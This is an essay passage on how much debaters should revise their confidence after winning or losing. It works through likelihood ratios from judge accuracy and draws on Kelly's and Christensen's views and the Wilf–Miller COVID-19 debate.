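Debaters should give a verdict more weight the more often such judges are right. Suppose a debater is 80% confident after considering all the arguments, and then loses. In Carro and colleagues' main experiment, about 58% of people chose the right answer after reading a debate. A verdict from one such judge has a likelihood ratio of 0.58/0.42, or about 1.4, so losing should lower her confidence only to about 74%, and winning would have raised it to about 85%. But if she loses before two expert judges who are each right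 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, her confidence should fall to 20%. Judges who watch the same debate may be misled by the same speaker, so the second verdict will usually be weaker evidence than an independent one.

On Kelly's view, whether debaters should change their minds depends on the reasons rather than on who won. If a debater loses because she forgot a statistic, she may be entitled to keep her opinion, and her opponent has no reason to become more confident. Saar Wilf attributed his defeat in the COVID-19 debate partly to Peter Miller's greater command of detail. If Wilf's reasons were better, he was right to keep his view. But a debater with worse reasons could offer the same explanation just as sincerely, so the explanation alone is little evidence either way. A loser who wants to know whose reasons were better could ask someone with no stake in the dispute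 to review the arguments without a time limit.

The winner of a debate should be cautious too. The opponent probably still disagrees, and on Christensen's view that disagreement is still evidence that the winner may be wrong. The winner can discount the opponent's opinion if the debate exposed a mistake that a neutral listener would also recognise, such as a misread table, but not merely because the opponent defended the other side.
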